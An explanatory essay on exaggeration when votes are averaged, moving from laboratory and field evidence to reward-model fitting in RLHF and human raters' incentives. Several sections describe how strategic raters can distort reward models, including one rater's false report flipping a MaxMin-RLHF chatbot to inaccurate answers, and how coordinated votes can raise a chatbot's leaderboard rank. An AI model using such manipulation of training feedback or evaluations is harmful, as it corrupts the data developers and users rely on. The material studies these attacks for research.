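It is harder to work out how to exaggerate when there are several amounts to set. Puppe and Rollmann ran a laboratory experiment with 120 students in Karlsruhe in October 2015 and wrote it up in 2021. The students were in fixed groups of five, and each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups averaged the proposals. The other half used a normalized median, which takes the median amount proposed for each project and scales the three amounts to add up to 100. The students first played five rounds knowing only their own peak (the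 division they most preferred), then three rounds knowing everyone's.

Under the mean rule, honest votes soon became rare. In the first round, 21 per cent of votes matched the voter's peak exactly, but by the fifth only 2 per cent did. Over the whole experiment, 36 per cent of votes under the mean rule exactly matched the equilibrium votes Puppe and Rollmann had calculated, and 49 per cent were at or near them.

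For most participants, the equilibrium vote was simply to give all the money to their favourite project. But in one set of peaks, all five people wanted the third project to get the most, with ideal amounts of 70, 70, 60, 55 and 55. If they all gave it everything, it would get 100, more than any of them wanted. In equilibrium, the two people who want 55 vote against their favourite, one giving everything to the first project and the other to the second. Only 11 per cent of votes on these peaks matched the equilibrium, though 28 per cent were best responses to the previous round. The students were good at exaggerating in favour of the project they liked most, but much worse at working out when to vote against it.

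Under the normalized median, 19 per cent of votes were honest, against 6 per cent under the mean. The group also did better, with an average payoff per round of 39.3 against 33.3, even though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen peaks for which both rules have the same equilibrium outcome. This is probably because people rarely play the equilibrium exactly, and many mistakes that would move the mean have no effect on the normalized median.

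### Why some experiments find less exaggeration

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), the first experiment on the mean rule, had people with assigned preferences vote on how much of a public good to provide. Renault and Trannoy describe the result as no strong misrepresentation, with outcomes between the honest and the strategic prediction. Puppe and Rollmann cite it as consistent with their own finding of extreme votes. Both descriptions can be right, since the outcomes in Cyprus also lay between the two predictions even though most votes in those groups were at the ends of the scale.

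Feedback is the best-supported explanation for differences between experiments. In Milan, people cast about a quarter of their votes at the predicted end at first, and the same people cast more than half there once they could see outcomes. Repetition alone had no such effect, at least over five rounds. The Cypriot students had even better feedback, since they could try a more extreme vote and immediately see what it would earn them.

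The evidence is mixed on whether knowing other people's peaks changes how people vote. Knowing them made no overall difference in Milan. In Karlsruhe, equilibrium votes were more common when everyone could see all the peaks, but those rounds always came last, when the students also had more experience.

Group size matters most for the theory, but none of these experiments isolates it. Students at the ends of the scale were a majority in groups of five in Cyprus and a minority in groups of 21 in Milan, but the Cypriot students also had more rounds and could revise their votes while watching the outcome. A proper test would keep the feedback and the stakes per person fixed while raising the number of voters from five to several hundred.

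### A real vote on €100

Economists have also studied votes in which people have opinions of their own. In July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 Karlsruhe students to divide real money between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden (*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, 2022). Each of 30 groups had €100 to divide, and half the groups used the mean of the votes while the other half used the median. The students voted once, online, and received nothing for themselves.

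The votes looked much the same under both rules, with no significant difference in their distribution or spread. Votes under the mean rule did not pile up at €0 and €100, as they would have if people had behaved as they did in the laboratory. Only about a fifth of all voters came within a euro of €0 or €100. The most common vote gave everything to the workshop, but many others were close to a 70–30 split in one direction or the other.

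Puppe and Rollmann also asked people whether they had voted for the division they liked best. Five of the 74 voters under the mean rule said they had not, and four of those had voted roughly as the best-response formula recommends. One wanted the workshop to get €80, expected it to get €64, and voted for €100. Some people may have exaggerated without admitting it, but the comparison between the two rules doesn't depend on what people reported, since voters had a reason to exaggerate under the mean and almost none under the median. With 74 votes under one rule and 66 under the other, the test could have missed a modest amount of exaggeration, but it is very unlikely to have missed a general shift to the extremes.

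A lack of influence can't explain this honesty. A typical group had only about five voters, so each had roughly the same weight as a student in Cyprus. Voters expected about nine per group, but by Puppe and Rollmann's classification, 81 per cent of those under the mean rule still overestimated how far their vote had moved the outcome. Such overestimates could in principle make people exaggerate in large votes, but they did not have that effect here.

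The voters had no practice and no feedback, and most students in Milan didn't exaggerate under those conditions either. The voters also had no money of their own at stake, and they may have cared about answering the question properly. One voter who gave the workshop €80 explained that he saw no reason why one project would be better for the community, but that he would probably never use the garden. He regarded an equal split as the right answer and his vote as a departure from it. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns each participant a number as their peak, so participants don't have such doubts about what their peak is.

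### Ski judges

Professional judges whose scores are averaged have plenty of practice, and some have a favourite competitor. In freeski halfpipe, an Olympic sport in which skiers perform jumps and tricks in a large channel of snow, judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) collected 29,383 scores from before and after officials began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

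Under the plain average, judges scored skiers from their own country 0.37 points higher than the rest of the panel did for the same run. When scoring a compatriot, they gave the panel's highest score 28 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 20 per cent for an unbiased judge. On average, this bias raised the result by 0.07 points, far less than the rule allowed. A judge who thought a run deserved 87 could raise the result by 2.6 points by writing 100.

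These judges had reasons not to exaggerate. The official results list every judge's score, a head judge watches for large discrepancies, and a judge who often disagrees with the panel may find it harder to get future work. The judges may also have cared about scoring fairly. Some of the bias could also be sincere, if judges prefer the style of skiing they grew up with. So the halfpipe scores show how people behave under the mean rule when others can check their reports against the same performance, whereas nobody can check Lena's opinion about cycle lanes in this way.

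After the change, the bias fell to 0.13 points, no longer distinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming makes judges more sincere. This is plausible, but the fall is not statistically significant across all the scores and is clearest in the men's finals. The panels also grew from five judges to six or seven at the same time, and a year later officials introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores.

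### The French training tax and rating ballots

None of these groups had more than 21 voters. The French training tax, a real vote by average, had a great many. According to Renault and Trannoy, it took 0.5 per cent of each firm's payroll and raised about €2 billion in 2011. A firm with a payroll of €1 million would have paid €5,000, giving it a weight of one in 400,000. Most firms funded a single school or programme, which fits the prediction of extreme reports.

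Renault and Trannoy describe this pattern without giving the share of firms or the amounts. A larger problem is that nobody knows the firms' peaks. A firm that recruits from one business school may simply want that school to have as much money as possible, and then giving it everything is sincere. Schools also had good reason to court individual firms, because the tax supplied 22 per cent of the budget of ESSEC, a leading business school, and 10 to 15 per cent at others.

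Data on how firms changed their choices over time could separate the two explanations. Suppose a firm wants a certain school to get 3 per cent of all the training money. If the firm is trying to move the total, it should stop funding the school once the school's share rises above 3 per cent, but if it is supporting a partner, it has no reason to stop. Renault and Trannoy don't report such data, so the training tax is consistent with their theory but is only a weak test of it.

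Trials of rating ballots in France have a different limitation, which is that the ballots don't affect who wins. During the 2012 presidential election, Antoinette Baujard, Herrade Igersheim, Jean-François Laslier and other researchers asked French voters to try out such ballots. Many people in trials of this kind give middling ratings. Nuñez and Laslier predict that strategic voters in a large election will use only the ends of a rating scale, or could do so without losing anything. The middling ratings don't contradict this prediction, because voters in the trials had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

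The trials are more informative about expressive voting. A person who enjoys giving a favourite top marks and everyone else zero can do so on a ballot that doesn't count. If most voters felt that way, middling ratings would be rare in the trials, but voters used them often. This suggests that many people are content to express a moderate opinion when they have no strategic reason to exaggerate.

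## What reward model fitting averages, and whether exaggeration pays there

A rater can exaggerate only as far as the rating form allows. On some forms, raters score each answer, say from 0 to 10. On others, they compare two answers and mark which is better and by how much, and on the simplest they mark only which is better. In all three cases, engineers fit a reward model to the replies of many raters. The fit takes some kind of average, and the form determines what is averaged.

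### Scores, grades and choices

Engineers can fit raters' scores by least squares. For each answer, this means choosing the predicted score with the smallest total squared distance from the raters' scores, which is their mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with enough data such a fit gives every answer its average value to the raters. This is the mean rule again, except that raters care about the predicted scores only because they affect which answers the chatbot gives. The chatbot will favour answers with high scores, so someone who scores answers is in much the same position as Marta when she rated the library, the pool and the car park.

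Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises pupils on applying to college. A minority of its users need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the rest would slightly rather read about something else. Suppose 80 per cent of the raters are well off and score an answer that mentions the grant 4 out of 10 and an answer that leaves it out 5. The other 20 per cent score the two answers 10 and 2. The averages are 5.2 and 4.4, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant. If every rater instead gives their preferred answer 10 and the other 0, the averages become 2 and 8, and the majority gets its way despite its mild preference, as it did in the vote between plans A and B.

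Graded comparisons also leave room for exaggeration. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The amount was 6.34 for one pair, because the worse answer did not address the question, and 0.13 for another, where the better answer was only more formal. The researchers fitted the gaps between predicted scores to these amounts by least squares, so the gap for a pair of answers is the average of the amounts people name for it.

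Raters didn't pay the amounts they named, so a high figure cost them nothing directly. But the amounts came out of a fixed total budget, and a rater who named high figures everywhere would have run out. Raters could still have spent most of the budget on the few questions they cared about. Whitfill and Slocum had little reason to worry about this, because they treat raters as a way of measuring what the developer wants, not as people with competing interests.

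A form could also let raters answer in words, with engineers counting "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3. A rater with a mild preference could then triple their influence by ticking "much better". The three kinds of feedback compare as follows for a rater who slightly prefers answer A.

| Form | What the fit averages | Honest reply | Exaggerated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 | Scores | 6 for A, 5 for B | 10 for A, 0 for B |
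| Graded comparison | Grades | A is slightly better | A is much better |
| Plain choice | Choices | A | A |

### What a fit to choices reproduces

To see what a fit to plain choices averages, take a single question with answers A and B, and let g be the gap between their scores. The Bradley–Terry model says that a rater picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

If a share μ of the raters picked A, the average loss that the engineers minimise is

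−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p).

As the gap g rises, this loss changes at the rate p − μ, so it falls until p reaches μ and then rises. The best fit therefore has p = μ. If 70 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the model predicts that A will be chosen 70 per cent of the time. If each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as 0, μ is the mean of the raters' reports. So the fit follows the mean rule, with ballots that can only be 0 or 1.

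A reward model can't set a separate gap for every question, because it has to score answers that no rater has seen. Theorists usually assume that it describes each answer by a list of features, such as length or politeness, and that the score is a weighted sum of them. Write x for the difference in features between the two answers to a question. The best fit then satisfies

average over all questions of (p − μ)x = 0.

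The reward model matches the raters on each feature overall, though it need not match them on each question. Suppose half the questions are about history and half about cooking, and the only information the model has is that answer A is longer than answer B, by the same amount in every pair. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the longer answer on history and 60 per cent prefer it on cooking, the model has a single weight for length and predicts 70 per cent for both. This is the correct overall rate, but it is too low for history and too high for cooking.

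Real training also involves such compromises. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test questions while they trained a chatbot by direct preference optimization, which uses raters' choices without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27 per cent of the questions it rose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the matching condition to prove that a chatbot fitted to pooled choices satisfies each person exactly as well, on average, as one that answers every question by drawing a rater at random and copying their choice. In this sense the fit averages votes. The result depends on three assumptions.

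- Each person's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the same features that the model uses.
- The mix of questions is the same in training and in use.
- The chatbot picks between two answers with the probabilities the model predicts, so that it gives A 70 per cent of the time if the model predicts 70 per cent.

The assumption about features is exactly true only if engineers keep the chatbot's internal representation of answers fixed and train a final layer on top. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their guarantees apply only to the approximation if training also changes the representation or if the features leave out something people care about.

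The assumption about probabilities generally fails in the usual training for high scores, because the result depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. If the chatbot used to give A and B equally often, the best compromise between score and penalty gives A with odds of e^(g/β) to 1. This matches the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the chatbot gives A 98 per cent of the time.

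A weak penalty therefore brings the chatbot close to majority rule, and a single vote matters much more when raters are closely divided. With 1,000 raters and β = 0.1, switching one rater from B to A raises the chance of A by about 1 percentage point if the raters are evenly split, but by only about 0.001 points if 70 per cent support A. Under the mean rule, the switch would raise it by 0.1 points in both cases.

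### Do raters have an intensity to overstate?

Nadia rates answers for a company that weights its 1,000 raters equally. On one question, her own score for answer A is 0.5 higher than her score for the other answer. If she behaves as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, she picks A with probability 0.62. A coin toss would give 0.5, so her honest choice pulls the average towards A by 0.12 of a vote. If she were certain to pick A, the pull would be 0.5, about four times as strong.

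She gains by doing so. If she is certain to pick A, instead of picking it with probability 0.62, A's chances rise by 0.38/1,000, and her satisfaction rises by 0.5 times that amount. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that if raters' choices reflect the intensity of their preferences in this way, a rater who overstates all their intensities by the same factor always gains, and gains more the larger the factor. This is true for any weight above zero. There is no best factor, because however strongly Nadia claims to prefer A, the model still leaves a small chance that she picks B.

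| Gap between her scores | Honest chance of picking A | Increase in pull if she always picks A | Her gain, multiplied by the number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 20 times | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.1 times | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 times | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 times | 0.24 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.04 times | 0.07 |

By exaggerating, someone with a very mild preference can multiply their influence by 20 but hardly cares about the result, while someone with a very strong preference can barely increase theirs. The gain from exaggerating is greatest when the gap between how much a person values the two options is about 1.3.

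Like the cyclist who wanted as much money for cycle lanes as possible, Nadia does best by exaggerating as much as she can, whatever the other raters do. A smaller weight reduces her gain but doesn't change her best strategy. With 1,000 raters, she gains 0.0002 on this question, and a slight dislike of misreporting would outweigh that.

The same paper has another result that seems to conflict with this one. Under the same assumptions, the fit is strategyproof if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slightly. Nadia's vote for A is already as strong as a vote can be, and her only alternative is to vote for B, which makes the chatbot worse for her.

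Honest votes are best on every question at once, even when questions share features. In the history and cooking example, a vote on a history question also changes the length of answers about cooking, so a rater might want to misreport on one topic to influence the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this would not help, because with all these side effects included, a vote changes the rater's total satisfaction by exactly as much as if it had affected only the question it was about.

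Both results describe the same fit but make different assumptions about what honest raters do. If an honest Nadia would sometimes pick B, she can gain by becoming more decisive, but once she always picks A, she cannot exaggerate any further. A further result covers raters who are nearly decisive. If every rater's gap is always at least 3, everyone picks their preferred answer at least 95 per cent of the time, and the features of the chatbot's answers differ from the fully decisive case by at most 5 per cent of the average difference between two answers. This limit is of little use if raters are close to indifferent on even one question, because it depends on each person's smallest gap.

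Nadia will probably see this pair of answers only once, so she can't pick A 62 per cent of the time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. For her, exaggerating would mean making up her mind and picking the answer she likes better, which the instructions ask for and few people would feel bad about. If she hesitates because the answers are hard to judge, she may not be able to exaggerate without reading them more carefully.

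In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues count raters as honest if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true preferences, and as strategic if their choices follow the probabilities for some other preferences. They don't let raters flip individual choices afterwards, because that would make it hard to distinguish manipulating the result from correcting a slip.

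Raters can also differ in decisiveness without trying to influence the result. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that raters vary in expertise, attention and consistency, but that the standard model treats them all as following the same pattern. If two raters both have a gap of 0.5, but one always picks A and the other picks it 62 per cent of the time, the consistent rater has four times the influence.

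Raters can change which answer wins by always picking the one they prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A with a gap of 0.5 and 40 per cent prefer B with a gap of 3. If they choose honestly, following the Bradley–Terry probabilities, A gets only 39 per cent of all choices, because the first group often picks B and the second rarely picks A. B therefore wins, and it also has the higher total satisfaction. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins with 60 per cent because it has more supporters.

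This makes decisiveness look harmful, but the probabilities may be a poor measure of intensity. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Raters may choose consistently because a difference is easy to see or because it matters. When the researchers predicted the amounts raters said they would pay on new questions, a model trained on such amounts had 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on plain choices.

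Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every rater picks the answer they prefer, no method can use the pooled choices alone to always rank answers by their average value to the raters, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores instead follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the others.

### One rater against a hundred

Pooling choices also discards information about who made them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers. Half the raters value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. All three answers do equally well in the pooled choices. Fitting the two groups separately can show that B is a compromise worth 0.5 to everyone, whereas A and C are each worth nothing to half the raters.

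Zhong and colleagues therefore fit a separate reward model to each group, or to each rater, and then combine the rewards. One way is to add them up and train the chatbot to maximise the total. They assume in their analysis that nobody misreports strategically.

Exaggeration can have a much larger effect in separate fits than in a pooled fit. Suppose Nadia picks the longer answer in 62 of 100 similar questions. A separate fit treats her consistency as a measure of how much she cares, and gives her a gap of 0.49 in favour of long answers. If she picks the longer answer 99 times, her gap is 4.6, more than nine times as large. If she picks it every time, her gap grows until it reaches whatever limit the engineers have set. A pooled fit counts her votes, so going from 62 to 100 choices would only quadruple her pull.

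Kleine Buening and colleagues use a small example to show that maximising the total is not strategyproof. Suppose Nadia cares only about detail and Omar only about humour, each with a strength of 1. The engineers have enough data to learn each person's reported preferences exactly.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Humour | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
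| Total if Nadia claims to dislike humour | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Nadia and Omar choose honestly, the chatbot gives A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If Nadia always marks down humour, although she is indifferent to it, the chatbot gives B. Her satisfaction rises to 0.75 and Omar's falls to zero. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. When Nadia pretends to dislike humour, she appears to be the least satisfied rater under A, so the method switches the chatbot to B to raise her satisfaction.

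Their other example shows how much damage one person can do. In a version with convenient numbers, a hundred raters care only about accuracy, each with a strength of 1. Nadia, the 101st, cares only about a certain catchphrase, also with a strength of 1. The engineers cap each rater's strength at 100. Answer A scores 0.9999 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer B is inaccurate and scores only 0.01 for the catchphrase, but it scores 0.99995 for rhyme, which nobody cares about.

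If everyone is honest, A has a total of 99.99 and B has 0.01. Nadia can't win by overstating her love of the catchphrase, because even a strength of 100 adds only 1 to B's total. But she can win by pretending to care only about rhyme, with a strength of 100. B's total is then 99.995, just above A's, and the chatbot gives everyone rhyming, inaccurate answers. The raters' true satisfaction falls from 99.99 to 0.01, and that 0.01 is all Nadia's.

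Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Nadia gains only 0.01, so she would have to care very little about everybody else, and about lying, to do this. Her gain could rise to 0.5 if B contained 0.5 of the catchphrase and 0.866 of rhyme. She could then report a strength of 50 for the catchphrase and 86.6 for rhyme, which would use up her limit of 100 (the overall strength is the square root of the sum of the squares) and bring the total for B to 100.

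Nadia's false report weighs as much as the honest reports of the hundred other raters combined, because the limit on a report is 100 and each of them uses only a hundredth of it. Under the mean rule, she could move the outcome by at most 1/101 of the scale. The proof makes the others' preferences weaker as their number grows, so that their combined strength always equals the most that one person can report. If the others also exaggerated and reported a strength of 100 for accuracy, the total for A would be 9,999 and Nadia's lie would achieve nothing.

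A chatbot that maximises the total switches to giving B every time as soon as B is ahead, so a lead of 0.005 has the same effect as a lead of 50. But in the pooled fit that reproduces the raters' votes, a slight change in the totals would change the chatbot's behaviour only slightly.

### What penalties change

The penalty for straying from earlier behaviour softens this jump. Whitfill and Slocum note that this penalty is mathematically equivalent to limiting the engineers to chatbots close enough to the original. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave it out of their proof about MaxMin-RLHF to keep the notation simple, but its effect on the rhyming example is easy to work out.

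Suppose β is 1, measured against the total reward, and the original chatbot gave A and B equally often. When everyone is honest, A is so far ahead that the trained chatbot almost never gives B. Nadia's lie puts B ahead by 0.005, and the chatbot gives B 50.1 per cent of the time. The penalty halves the damage, but one rater's lie still removes half of everyone's satisfaction.

If the original chatbot gave the rhyming answer only once in a thousand times, the lie has almost no effect, and B stays at about 0.1 per cent. B needs a lead of about 7 to become as common as the other answer. With 90 accuracy-loving raters instead of 100, Nadia's lie puts B ahead by 10, and the chatbot rhymes 96 per cent of the time. So this penalty protects people mainly against behaviour that the original chatbot rarely showed, and a large enough lead can overcome it.

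Engineers can also penalise large weights when they fit the reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate that this shifts a pooled fit away from the raters' choices and towards 50 per cent, by an amount proportional to the size of the fitted weights. Suppose 80 per cent of the raters pick A on a single question with one feature. With a modest penalty (a coefficient of 0.1), the model predicts 71 per cent instead of 80, and one more vote for A moves the prediction about two thirds as far as it would without the penalty.

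In the office, giving everyone's request less weight made people exaggerate more, because each was aiming for a particular temperature. Nadia wants her preferred answer as often as possible, so a weaker vote doesn't change how she should vote. But the penalty does weaken the guarantee for decisive raters. When questions share features, the side effects of a vote no longer cancel exactly, so a rater could gain slightly by voting against their own preference.

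### What fixed questions change

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that engineers choose the questions in advance. Nadia can then praise rhyme only if some of the pairs she sees differ in rhyme, and her replies can't change how thoroughly the questions cover it. Engineers could remove those pairs, but then they would learn nothing about whether people like rhyme. The method of Zhong and colleagues is pessimistic, meaning that it assumes low rewards for behaviour the data barely cover.

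Even with a fixed set of questions, plain choices are safe only if the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. Suppose ten raters compare answers to two training questions. In the first, the answers differ only in whether they cite sources. In the second, one answer cites sources and is friendly, and the other does neither. Once the chatbot is in use, it chooses between answers that all cite sources and differ only in friendliness. Nadia, one of the raters, likes both sources and friendliness. Counting her honest votes, 7 of the 10 raters choose the answer with sources in the first question, and 8 choose the friendly answer with sources in the second. The fit attributes most of the second answer's support to its sources, and it predicts that people will choose a friendly answer over an unfriendly one 63 per cent of the time.

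If Nadia votes against sources on the first question, support for them drops to 6 out of 10. The fit now puts more weight on friendliness, and the prediction rises to 73 per cent. She has made the chatbot friendlier by voting against an answer she prefers. This lie doesn't depend on how strongly she states a preference, so making raters decisive doesn't prevent it. It works because the first question appears in training but never comes up in use, so she loses nothing by lying there.

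Raters who choose which questions to answer can gain influence without answering falsely. In the pooled fit, a rater's weight on a question is their share of the votes on it. If Nadia skips the topics that don't interest her and answers every question about poetry, she has more say over poetry than a rater who spreads the same number of answers evenly across all topics.

Public chatbot leaderboards let voters choose the questions, and this can affect the rankings. Visitors type in a question, read the answers of two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one, and the site ranks the chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attacks on a public dataset of about 100,000 such votes on 55 chatbots. In one attack, voters ask questions only in a language in which a favoured chatbot does well, then vote for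 the better answer. The favoured chatbot rises in the ranking even though every vote is honest.

In another attack, the manipulator casts false votes, choosing the favourite whenever it appears and otherwise the worse of the two chatbots. Votes between two rivals matter because a chatbot's fitted score depends on the strength of those it has beaten, so a strong rival's defeat by a weak one can help the favourite. This simple rule raised some chatbots by up to 15 places, and a slower method that calculates the best vote each time raised some by 20. The proof that decisive raters should be honest doesn't apply to these voters, because they care about one chatbot's rank, not the answers they are comparing.

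Fleisig and colleagues allowed their manipulator up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the dataset. Raising a chatbot by two or three places took less than 2 per cent of the votes, but that can still mean nearly 2,000 votes from one source. A company with a product to promote could realistically mount such an attack, but the results are less relevant to an ordinary visitor who votes a few times.

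## Whether people who rate AI outputs exaggerate

Most people who rate AI outputs have no favourite chatbot to promote and cast too few votes to manipulate a leaderboard. The results on reward models show that an ordinary rater could still gain a little by exaggerating. But the argument that raters will exaggerate also depends on their caring how the chatbot turns out and on exaggeration having no downside for them. Both conditions are doubtful for people who rate answers for a living. Researchers do not seem to have measured exaggeration directly among people whose ratings train a chatbot. The closest experiments compare people who know they are training a system with people who don't.

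### Giving up money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. They told about half of these people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the others did, by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

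Participants received 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer reduced their expected payment by about 0.6 cents.

A second experiment, with more than 330 people, added a group who trained an AI that only other people would encounter. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to encounter the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were not training an AI. So people care how an AI behaves even if they will never use it, at least when acting on that concern costs them less than a cent.

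It is less clear that these people exaggerated. The training group demanded more than people who weren't training an AI, whose choices show what people accept when only their own money is at stake. But someone can honestly say yes to "Would I take $2?" and no to "Should an AI offer people $2?" The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them, and people who feel watched may insist more on fairness.

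A later study makes calculated exaggeration look less likely. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that the AI would respond to proposals in a later session, possibly including their own. A calculating person would accept low offers, both for the money and to train the AI to accept low offers too. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which cost them money now and probably later. They seem to have shown the AI what they thought was right without working out what would earn them the most, and in that respect they resemble expressive voters more than strategic ones.

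The changed behaviour can also continue after it stops serving a purpose. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who had trained an AI kept to their stricter standard when they played again, even after learning that their new choices would train nothing.

### One trainer among a hundred

Each of Treiman and colleagues' participants could have thought the AI was learning only from them. A rater for a chatbot company is one of many, and Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether being one of many matters. In their experiment, one person in each pair chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner who had no say. A program trained on such choices then predicted what the person would choose in a 31st round, and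 its prediction determined half of both players' earnings.

The researchers trained the program on either each participant's choices alone, the participant's and one other person's, or the participant's and 99 other people's. Participants chose the selfish division more often when other people's choices also trained the program, even if there was only one other person.

Money could explain this, since a person who shares the training has less control over the 31st round and more reason to take what they can now. To check, the researchers had each person in another group train a program alone, and the program decided the earnings of a different pair. These people could not earn anything from its decision either, yet they were about as generous as people who trained a program for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training weakens people's sense of responsibility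 for others. They also rule out incentives as the cause in the published version (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025).

People tried less hard to influence the program when their weight was smaller. The theory predicts this when exerting influence has a cost, and in this experiment being generous cost people money in each of the 30 rounds. But nobody could exaggerate on a scale, because every choice was between two ways of dividing money. On a rating form, a weaker sense of responsibility could instead increase exaggeration, by making people feel less guilty about giving a false score.

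### Training a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and analysed how 657 people used it. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people pressed, and only the instructions varied between participants.

Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The other half believed the study was about what the general population likes, which puts them in nearly the same position as raters whose judgements are pooled. In a five-minute session, people who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average and quickly skipped 3.0 more.

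The researchers also told some people that the player would learn mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it would learn mainly from how long they listened. People in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the "listening time" group. Some of this difference could come from people doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that behaviour also changed in ways the instructions never mentioned. For example, people in the "listening time" group used the like and dislike buttons less than people who were told nothing about how the player learned.

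So people adapt their feedback to what they believe a system does with it, but rating more songs is not the same as exaggerating. Someone who rates twelve songs honestly gives the player more information than someone who rates six. Cen and colleagues count likes and dislikes together, without knowing which songs people enjoyed.

What participants wrote afterwards is better evidence of misreporting. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they love the band and wanted to hear similar songs. Others withhold likes from songs they enjoy so that the service won't recommend too many like them. ChatGPT classified about 47 per cent of participants as describing such adaptations in their behaviour on real platforms. That figure is rough, since it varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten attempts.

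These people misreport for a different reason from Marta. Someone whose feedback shapes only their own recommendations has a weight of nearly one, and under the mean rule a person with a weight of one should tell the truth. They misreport because a thumbs-up cannot express "more from this band, but not this song". People also understate their opinion when they withhold a like, so this feedback can make opinions look milder as well as stronger.

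### Paid raters

Full-time raters work for companies that can check them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two common checks. Designers can compare a rater's answers with "gold-standard" answers they have written, or measure how well raters agree with one another. Designers must also decide whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected answers.

Such checks can make exaggeration expensive. Suppose Nadia thinks an answer deserves 6 out of 10 but writes 10, and the company averages her score with those of 999 others. Her exaggeration raises the average by 0.004 points. Even if each point is worth $10 to her, she gains only 4 cents. If the false score adds one percentage point to her risk of losing work worth $200, its expected cost is $2. Many paid raters may not care about the outcome at all, since they may never use the chatbot or find out what effect their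 scores had.

But agreement checks reward Nadia for matching the other raters, even if they exaggerate. If most of them habitually give a 10 to anything decent, her honest 6 looks like the mistake. Gold-standard answers avoid this problem as long as the designers use the scale the way they want raters to.

How well a check catches exaggeration also depends on what the company wants from its raters. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence about facts or public opinion, and raters who have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. If Nadia stands in for the designers, her own taste shouldn't affect her scores, and a gold-standard answer will expose an exaggerated one. If she represents the public, Coyne argues, designers should expect disagreement and have no reason to judge her by how well she agrees with others. Instructions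 for representatives may also ask whether a chatbot should be able to give a certain answer, which draws their attention to the rating's consequences. Raters who are given a real say therefore have more reason to exaggerate, and the company has less basis for correcting them.

Some theorists assume that paid raters misreport. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, model workers who do so to gain influence or pay. Their evidence includes research showing that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie on screening questions, for example by claiming to own a certain device to get better-paid work. Some paid workers will therefore lie for money, but raters who want money usually have a reason to please whoever checks their work and seldom have a reason to steer the chatbot.

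### Ordinary users

ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to judge carefully. Companies can't easily check these ratings, because they don't control what users ask and can't require anyone to rate the same answer twice.

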